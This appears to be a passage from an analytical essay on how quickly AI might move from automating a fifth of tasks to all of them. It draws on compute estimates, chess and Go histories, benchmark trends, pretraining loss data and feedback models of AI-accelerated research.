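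| AlphaGo Zero, upper figure | 4 | 1.25 OOMs | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Brain size, upper figure | 6 | 0.8 OOMs | 20 months | 8 months |

Greenblatt's best guess is close to Davidson's four OOMs. If each OOM adds four SDs, AI would go from average to unrivalled in about a year at the recent pace. Greenblatt gives more weight to evidence from AI models so far than to evidence from brains, but expects AI to move towards the steeper returns once it is well past human ability.

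The width of the window also depends on where it starts. Greenblatt guesses that the median employee of a leading AI company might be 1.5 SDs above the median of the wider field, and the company's few best researchers 4.5 SDs above. The three-SD gap between them corresponds to 2.5 OOMs at his best guess, or about two years at the recent pace.

Measuring progress in SDs may make the last stretch look too quick. Greenblatt also tries measuring it by rank, supposing that each OOM improves AI's rank twentyfold, say from 2,000th best to 100th. Someone four SDs above the median ranks about 63rd in a field of two million. Getting from there to the top takes 0.8 OOMs by the SD method but 1.4 by rank. He expects ranks to be more accurate near the top of the human range, where past AI systems have progressed more slowly than the SD method predicts.

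### What decades of chess and Go suggest

Yudkowsky has argued that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny on any sensible scale of intelligence. If so, AI would pass through the human range almost at once. AI Impacts tested this against history and found that AI usually took decades to get from weak human play to the best human play.

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise as they beat stronger opponents. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, in 1957, at about 800, a beginner's rating. The best program passed the highest human rating 49 years later, in 2006. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives a figure of over 30 years for Go. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner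 to high professional level in StarCraft, a computer strategy game.

Comparing these histories with the compute window requires converting the years back into OOMs. In the data that Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected for *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, the computing used by chess programs grew by about 0.14 OOMs a year, so 49 years amounts to about seven OOMs. They also found that ten times more computing went with a gain of 242 Elo points. At that rate, the distance from 800 to the highest human rating, 2882, is 8.6 OOMs. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, planned on only 200 points per OOM, which would make the distance more than ten OOMs.

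Chess therefore had a wide human range, but crossing it took half a century mainly because compute grew slowly. At 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, seven to nine orders of magnitude would take about six to seven years. Better algorithms also improved chess programs, so the range may be wider in effective compute than in raw compute.

Much of this range has no economic importance, because nobody pays a beginner to play chess. If professional play starts at around 2200, the highest human rating is 682 points above that, or 2.8 OOMs. The reviewer of Davidson's report raises the same objection about Go, where only the very best players can make a living.

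There are good reasons to doubt that these numbers carry over to pretrained models. The chess data measure the compute a program uses while playing, mostly to look further ahead. If each player has ten options per turn, looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. Pretraining instead uses compute to improve the model's judgement, and the returns may differ. Programmers also wrote most of the older systems by hand for one game. Finally, part of the human range in chess comes from practice, and AI Impacts suggests that general intelligence may behave differently because practice matters less to it.

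Systems that learn have sometimes crossed the human range much faster. AlphaGo Zero crossed the top of that range in Go within about a day of training. AI took more than 14 years to match an untrained person at recognising objects in photographs, but only three more to match a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). The histories of chess and Go are good evidence that the human range in a skill isn't negligible, but they're a poor guide to how many OOMs of compute a pretrained model needs to cross it.

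### How uneven skills widen the window

The width of the compute window depends on how far apart in compute different skills reach human level, so even a perfect measurement of the human range in one skill wouldn't establish it. The reviewer calls using one for the other a category error, because AI has already passed the entire human range in some domains while barely entering it in others. The gap can be large even between two board games. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top Go professional, used roughly 7,500 times as much computing as the chess computer Deep Blue, a difference of almost four orders of magnitude.

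Suppose AI needs 4.2 OOMs to go from median to best in any given field, and its weakest field is three OOMs behind its strongest. If automation requires only a median professional's ability, the window is the three OOMs between the first field to reach that standard and the last, and the human range doesn't matter. If the window runs from matching the median in AI's strongest field to matching the best person in its weakest, it is the sum of the two distances, or 7.2 OOMs. At 1.2 OOMs a year, these windows take 2.5 and six years.

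The exam results suggest that skills can also improve at different rates. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, scores rose by 1.9 SDs in calculus and 0.5 on the SAT. At those rates, gaining five SDs would take fewer than three such steps in calculus but ten on the SAT. Individual exams are noisy, so the real difference may be smaller. Still, Greenblatt expects AI to be "radically superhuman" at some subtasks by the time it matches top experts in a whole profession.

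The window could be wider still because tasks differ in the kind of training they need. Davidson's report suggests that language tasks span more than four OOMs, and that tasks AI has to learn by reinforcement learning need more than four extra. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* points out that these may add up, which would put more than eight OOMs between the easiest language task and the hardest reinforcement learning task. This widens the window only if tasks at both extremes have economic value.

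Perception and movement may also lag behind other skills. Davidson counts as cognitive anything the human brain does at work, including processing what a plumber sees. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* stresses that such abilities feel effortless to people but often take enormous amounts of computing. It assumes a seven-OOM gap between cognitive and physical tasks. If a gap anywhere near that size also holds for training, these skills alone could make the window wider than Davidson's best guess, even if AI had mastered all office work at nearly the same time.

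### More recent estimates

*GATE*, from 2025, uses a wider window than Davidson by default. It sets the width at about 0.52 of the remaining distance to full automation, which is roughly 11 OOMs, so the window is almost six OOMs. The suggested range of fractions, from about 0.4 to 0.8, gives a window of between four and nine OOMs. Crossing six OOMs takes 12 years at 0.5 OOMs a year and five years at 1.2.

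*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) drops the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks. It estimates how much effective compute advanced AI needs by extrapolating METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, on the view that benchmark trends are now better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

Those measurements also allow a rough estimate of the width. Suppose AI can do a modest share of work once it can handle one-hour tasks, and nearly all of it once it can handle tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours). That is a little over seven doublings, which would take 2.5 to 4.3 years at METR's earlier rate of one every four to seven months. At Greenblatt's pace, effective compute would grow by three to five OOMs in that time, which again is close to Davidson's figure. The endpoints are guesses, though, and the tasks are mostly in software, where AI is unusually strong,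 so including weaker areas would widen the window. If the doublings speed up, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* forecasts, the window would be narrower.

Even the widest estimates of the window don't imply a very long transition. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider the objection that AI will automate work too slowly to cause explosive economic growth. The largest plausible estimate they found for the gap between AI noticeably affecting the economy and full automation was around ten OOMs. They think more hardware and better algorithms would close even that gap "fairly quickly". Ten OOMs would take 20 years at 0.5 OOMs a year, and a little over eight years at 1.2.

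Erdil and Besiroglu think takeoff could take 30 to 40 years at most, and consider 80 years implausible. If ten OOMs took 30 to 40 years, effective compute would grow by only 0.25 to 0.33 OOMs a year. The slower of Cotra's two rates, 0.26, is in that range, but her forecast reaches that rate only after spending on training runs has stopped growing quickly.

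## Have compute and algorithms in fact improved steadily?

The reply to step 4 calculates the crossing time by dividing the window by a constant speed. If the speed rises partway through, the crossing takes less time than that. Compute has grown fairly steadily, but developers have been getting more out of it, and most measures of AI ability have risen about twice as fast since 2024 as before.

### Compute, chips and algorithms

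Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs. It estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has grown a little more slowly, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or 0.5 OOMs. If both are right, the largest runs are using a growing share of the world's chips, and in Davidson's toy model that share eventually reaches a ceiling.

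Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. Epoch AI's researchers found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. That is 0.45 OOMs a year, with a range of 0.26 to 0.72. Adding this to the growth in compute gives 0.9 to 1.4 OOMs a year, which fits Greenblatt's figure of 1.2. A window of four OOMs would then take 2.8 to 4.7 years.

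A small-scale experiment suggests slower progress in algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired publicly known recipes for building models with public collections of training text, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together that is a factor of about 44 in six years, or 0.27 OOMs a year.

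Public recipes may lag behind what the leading companies use. Measuring algorithms at this scale is also a problem, because the largest run when Davidson wrote his report was 300,000 times bigger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who already used that design and scaled up from the smaller run to the larger one would gain another factor of 3.6 without inventing anything. Some of the measured progress in algorithms therefore depends on growth in compute and would stop if runs stopped growing.

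### Epoch AI's search for a speed-up

Inputs can grow steadily while abilities speed up, so it helps to measure abilities directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this with four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale
- METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, on a logarithmic scale
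- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the test, so a curve that fit only the past data would score badly.

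The first three measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. A pair of straight lines fitted them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off rise, followed by a trend two to three times steeper. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The cause is uncertain too, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer on each question at about the same time.

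WeirdML showed no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest change would be hard to detect.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best on such problems because every attempt can be clearly marked right or wrong. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. If it hasn't, skills are moving further apart and the compute window is getting wider, even as AI crosses parts of it faster.

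Epoch AI later estimated that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models gives 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. That month Epoch AI scored Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, the top of the interval. One score can't establish a second speed-up, but there is no sign of a slowdown in it.

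### Tasks have lengthened faster than compute has grown

METR's time horizons show a similar change. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts it at about 3.6 months and reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks.

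| Doubling time | Growth in task length per year |
|---|---|
| 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 135 days | 6.5 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times |

Historically, task length grew slightly more slowly than training compute. It now grows about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in compute goes with a much larger gain in task length than it used to.

One explanation is that developers were catching up on reinforcement learning. Suppose reinforcement learning starts as 1% of the compute in a training run. A developer can make it ten times bigger and raise the total by only 9%, or a hundred times bigger and roughly double the total. Total compute would look smooth while the part that teaches models to carry out long tasks grew a hundredfold. This can't last, because once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the run, it can grow only about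 as fast as the run does. If this explanation is right, horizons should return to roughly their old pace of growth, but they hadn't by November 2026.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it equally harder for AI. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed the easier range by early 2025, when their horizon was about an hour. The unevenness therefore makes the earlier trend look faster than it was and can't explain the later speed-up.

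A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Davidson's window counts tasks that organisations could profitably hand to AI, so the internal figures are arguably closer to what it measures.

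METR's newer tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests that require judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

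### Why pretraining loss was supposed to slow down

Most of the speed-up so far seems to come from reinforcement learning, which developers do after pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI released evidence that pretraining has sped up as well.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 60% gives 0.51. The pretraining loss is the average over every word or word fragment in the test text. Researchers also call it average log-perplexity.

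Under the power law described earlier, loss falls by about the same fraction with every OOM of compute. Suppose the fraction is 11% and compute grows by one OOM a year. A loss of 1.00 would fall to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.70, so the yearly improvement would shrink from 0.11 to 0.10 to 0.09. Loss also has a floor, because nobody can perfectly predict what someone will write next. A graph of loss against time should therefore flatten if compute and algorithms improve at a steady exponential rate, and steepen only if at least one of them starts improving faster.

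*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress when they set safety limits.

In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability a model gave the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2% a year, and now rises by about 17%.

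### From 3.5 years to six months

Suppose the transition takes place over a window of loss 0.077 wide. If loss falls by 0.022 a year, models take 3.5 years to cross the window. If it falls by 0.156 a year, they take six months, even though they still pass through every level of loss in between.

This calculation assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities, but OpenAI's models contradict that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Over the same period, ECI scores rose from 126 to 153. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not capture. Kaplan (2026) makes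 the same point about what loss omits in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's own loss curve.

If abilities can rise by more than 20 points with no change in loss, that rise alone can take AI across much of the window. Loss also seems able to improve faster without abilities keeping up, since a sevenfold speed-up in loss hasn't sped up abilities sevenfold. OpenAI's best ECI score was about 156 in February 2026, and by mid-November its GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2's 174. OpenAI's score therefore rose at about 23 points a year, roughly 1.6 times the trend of 14.

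The calculation also assumes that we know where the window begins and ends, but Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The calculation also treats loss on OpenAI's code as a guide to law, medicine and everything else, although a company could improve its predictions of code simply by training on more code.

The measurement is also in doubt. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so if the figures don't correct for this, they may understate early progress and make the old trend look too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

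Finally, the six-month figure rests on the assumption that the new rate will last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for that rate, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its earlier pretraining runs used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. This account fits Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had about the same loss as the much older GPT-4.5.

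According to gw, the best guide to the future is the average over the slow and fast periods. That average is a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate. The same window would then take roughly 20 months, still much less than the 3.5 years at the old rate. This account also shows how steady growth in the world's computing power can reach a single company's models in bursts.

### Mathematics as a test against the calendar

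Mathematics gives a rough check on this because the dates and results are public. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, which was enough for a gold medal. The problems all had known solutions, however.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. In October it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science; Scott Aaronson described the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In about 14 months, AI had gone from solving contest problems to solving some of the most famous open problems.

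That could mean the window in mathematics is narrow, since 14 months at 1.2 OOMs a year amount to only 1.4 OOMs of effective compute. It could also mean the crossing sped up. At twice the speed, the same 14 months cover 2.8 OOMs, about what chess programs needed to get from professional play to the highest human rating. Epoch AI's mathematics index supports a faster crossing, and gw guesses that the Navier–Stokes model shared its pretraining with GPT-6.2 Astra, which came after the break in the loss trend.

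OpenAI also put in far more effort per problem. *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), an article in Live Science, reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent. Olympiad contestants get nine hours, which is almost five orders of magnitude less. The 2025 models may also have run many attempts in parallel, though, which would make the gap smaller.

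Effort of this kind isn't part of training compute, so it can raise the best results without moving AI along the window. But a model has to be able to use it. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes between models that benefit from extra computing only up to the most they used on a task in training and models that keep improving past that point. Tillman thinks the ability to keep improving is more recent and probably speeds up the most impressive achievements in particular.

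Giving the 2025 models the 2026 budget would help separate the effect of better training from that of greater effort. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the dates whether the window is narrow, because either a faster crossing or a huge increase in effort could explain the 14 months. The dates do show that AI can go from student problems to historic ones in little more than a year, in a field where computers can check the answers.

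### A steeper slope or a jump?

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 times |
| METR time horizon | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 3.6 months | 1.9 times |
| WeirdML V2 index | One steady trend | The same trend | None |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls 0.022 a year | Falls 0.156 a year | 7.1 times |

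The closest thing to a jump in the ECI data is the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 in mid-September 2024, when its line for other models is at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the earlier pace. This is a noticeable step but not a discontinuity, which would have to equal many years of progress.

The change in slope mattered more than the initial step. After two years at 14 points a year instead of 6, models were 16 points ahead of the old trend, more than three times the size of that step. Greenblatt likewise found no very large jumps in 2025, despite much bigger training runs and far more reinforcement learning. The drop in loss since February 2026 is larger relative to its old trend, but OpenAI achieved it over several models, so it also looks more like a steeper slope than a single jump.

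Individual companies have changed pace at different times. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) attributes the 2024 speed-up to OpenAI's models, which were then setting most of the records. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the best available AI did not end up improving four times as fast. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same reinforcement learning boost, only later.

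METR used internal data to investigate Anthropic's speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also fits well, but that a jump alone does not.

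The reply to step 4 therefore has to assume faster growth, but it still works. If the twofold speed-up in abilities means that effective compute is now growing twice as fast as Greenblatt estimated, at 2.4 OOMs a year, crossing a window of four OOMs takes 20 months instead of 3.3 years. Crossing it in under six months would require a sevenfold speed-up, which so far appears only in OpenAI's loss.

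## What happens when AI speeds up its own development inside the window?

METR's data from inside Anthropic suggest that AI already helps speed up AI research. If this help grows as AI improves, developers will have better help with each part of the window than they had with the part before. They could then cross the window faster and faster without a jump at any point, even if the supply of chips grows smoothly.

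### A toy model of the feedback

Suppose AI research consists of many equally important tasks, and AI takes over a share f of them. The people who used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones. If AI does half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, so research goes twice as fast as long as AI keeps up with its half. In general, AI multiplies the speed of research by

1 ÷ (1 − f)

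which is 1.25 when AI does 20% of the tasks, 2 when it does half, and 10 when it does 90%.

Now suppose the share rises evenly from 20% to 100% as developers cross the window. Davidson's estimate for a window of four OOMs, with no help from AI, was eight years. The feedback shortens every part of the crossing, but mostly the end:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Time without AI's help | Time with AI's help |
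|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| 40% to 60% | 2 years | 1 year |
| 60% to 80% | 2 years | 0.6 years |
| 80% to 100% | 2 years | 0.2 years |
| Whole window | 8 years | 3.2 years |

With feedback, the crossing takes 40% of the original time, so it is 2.5 times as fast. If v is the speed without feedback, then df/dt = v ÷ (1 − f). The crossing time is the integral of (1 − f)/v from f = 0.2 to f = 1, which is 0.32/v, compared with 0.8/v without feedback.

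AI takes 2.4 years to go from 20% to 60%, but only about ten weeks to go from 80% to 100%. Someone who saw only the last stage might well call it a jump, although the share rises continuously.

A footnote in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy contains this calculation. He included it because he found it striking that his far more detailed simulation also gave a speed-up of about 2.5.

The match is partly luck, because the toy model leaves out large effects in both directions. It assumes AI only matches people's output on the tasks it takes over, but developers could run far more AIs than there were people doing those tasks. Davidson therefore treats 1 ÷ (1 − f) as the minimum boost and its cube as the maximum. At the maximum, AI that did half the tasks would make research eight times as fast, and the eight-year crossing would take about one year.

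On the other hand, the toy model speeds up everything that adds to effective compute, including spending, and it ignores the fact that good ideas get harder to find. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* show why it matters which inputs speed up. In their example, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress from 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year and the rate at which computing gets cheaper from 0.1 to 0.2, but growth in spending slows from 0.5 to 0.3 as budgets and chip supplies reach their limits. Total growth in effective compute rises only from 1 OOM a year to 1.3.

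### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, runs in steps. Each step calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and uses it to determine the share of tasks that AI can do. The model then adds AI's work to people's work in research on algorithms, research on chips, and the wider economy. From this it calculates how much algorithms and chips improve and how much spending grows, which together set the size of the next training run.

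With Davidson's best guess for every input, the crossing takes about 12 years without automation and about five with it. When he ran the model 10,000 times with varied inputs, the median crossing time was shorter, at about four years, because the typical window in those runs was narrower, at 3.3 orders of magnitude.

The figure fell again, to about three, because some runs assume AI research is easier to automate than other work. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already do 40% of the tasks in AI research. In the toy model, that head start would shorten the crossing from 3.2 years to 2.4.

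The acceleration in these runs comes late, as it does in the toy model. Five years before full automation, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.4 years in the median case, a gain of 0.13 OOMs a year. Two years before, it doubles every 1.2 years. One year before, it doubles about every ten weeks, so algorithms alone add 1.5 OOMs a year.

### Why AI that is easier to build takes off faster

Davidson's main results assume that full automation would probably take around 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He repeated the exercise with a median of about 10³¹:

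| Time to go from 20% to 100% of tasks | Median requirement 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

Lower requirements leave less room for a wide window. They also bring the window closer to the present, when developers can still cross much of it by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. But if full automation took less than about 10²⁸ FLOP, it might arrive before the world had the chips to run enough AIs to speed up research much.

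A slower takeoff can also bring full automation sooner. If the far end of the window stays fixed, a wider window starts earlier, so AI starts helping with research earlier. With a narrow window, AI starts helping later and then crosses the window quickly. Someone can therefore expect a fast takeoff without expecting it soon.

Davidson gives about a 15% chance to a takeoff of less than a year, even without any discontinuity. Most of the simulated takeoffs that fast combine a narrow window with plenty of room to increase the largest training run's share of the world's chips. In some, AI is also doing much of AI research before the crossing begins. He adds about ten percentage points to allow for discontinuities.

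### Experiments as a brake

Researchers also need chips to run experiments. Suppose half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments and half on thinking and programming. An AI that did all the thinking and programming instantly would only double the pace. To go faster, it would have to learn as much from fewer experiments.

This limit is central to the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace all the programmers at a leading company. The second ends with an AI that also has the research taste of the best human researcher, which is the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The third ends with superintelligence, an AI far better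 than the best people at almost everything.

Faster programming matters less as these stages go on, because the company runs short of chips for its experiments. Better taste still helps, because the company learns more from each experiment. The model's developers use the term "taste-only singularity" for a possible explosion sustained by improvements in taste, without more chips or better programming. It would happen if taste improved quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

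In the median case, if research taste is the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research takes 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster.

Takeoff can be quick even without a taste-only singularity, because the supply of chips also grows during takeoff. Using inputs from Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model omits AI's help with designing and making chips, and because companies could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

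*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that, if nobody slows down, it would take 1.5 years to go from an automated coder to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. Progress over those 18 months might be uneven. In Gan's own scenario, compute quadruples every year, and each quadrupling doubles the speed of research. By the end, AI also makes research ten times as fast for the same amount of compute. On those assumptions, the first half of the rise in ability takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

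### How well does AI choose experiments?

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how good AI's research taste was. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of it with eight new AI research problems, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results. The same separate AI wrote and ran the code in every run. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

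Twenty-four human experts also worked on the problems, at least two on each, with the same coding assistant and limits. The best expert attempt on each problem set the human standard. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model had a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. If Opus 5.5's multiplier were the same inside a leading company, letting it choose the experiments would be like having more than twice as much compute to run them.

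The final scores relative to the experts, however, have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear speed-up. The two measures can differ this much because progress on a problem often flattens out, so a slightly better researcher may reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. Which measure matters more depends on whether AI development needs the same results sooner or results that weaker researchers would never reach.

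Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. It found none with a component that was new to the literature, but none of the human experts' submissions had one either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent much, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI could open up a new line of research.

Each problem also came with a quick and reliable score, which frontier researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models roughly halved, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. The test did not include deciding which problems are worth solving.

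To estimate the effect on takeoff, they put their rate of improvement into the AI Futures Project's model, using August 2026 inputs from Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's developers. The chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the three-month trend continues, that it holds on a huge cluster as well as on one chip, and that the untested parts of taste improve just as fast. There is little evidence yet for any of these assumptions.

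### Harder ideas and unfinished automation

Suppose AI does all the AI research and runs on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. But researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each further doubling takes more research. Progress speeds up only if doubling the total research done so far more than doubles efficiency.

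Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of research yields about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, though he calls part of the data shaky. Because his estimate is above 1, he thinks a temporary explosion driven by software alone is more likely than not once AI can do everything.

Tadepalli argues that the condition requires AI both to become more efficient and to take over new research tasks quickly enough. If it only becomes more efficient at tasks it already does, the work left to people limits progress. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, unlimited AI labour would raise research output by at most about sixfold if AI did half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it did 90% of them. If AI instead learns new tasks without getting more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

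Tadepalli estimates that AI is taking over tasks easily fast enough for an explosion, with a return of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the 2 needed. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy. The model also leaves out the need for chips to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even when both returns exceed 1.

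A small amount of remaining human work can also make a large difference to whether progress sustains itself. Jaffe and Sherburn applied their results to an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself over most of the plausible range. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

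### Mediocre self-improvers and chain reactions

In their 2021 exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how this feedback would begin. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, so the effects should build up gradually. Yudkowsky answers that a nuclear chain reaction behaves very differently when each fission causes an average of 1.001 further fissions rather than 0.999. On this view, AI could improve gradually with little effect until it passes a threshold, and have an enormous effect soon afterwards.

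If each generation of neutrons in a reactor is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction shrinks by about 10% over 100 generations. At 1.001 times, it grows by about 11%. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has practically died out and the second has grown 22,000-fold. This happens quickly in a reactor because a generation of neutrons lasts a fraction of a second, but it would take much longer with AI models, whose generations last months.

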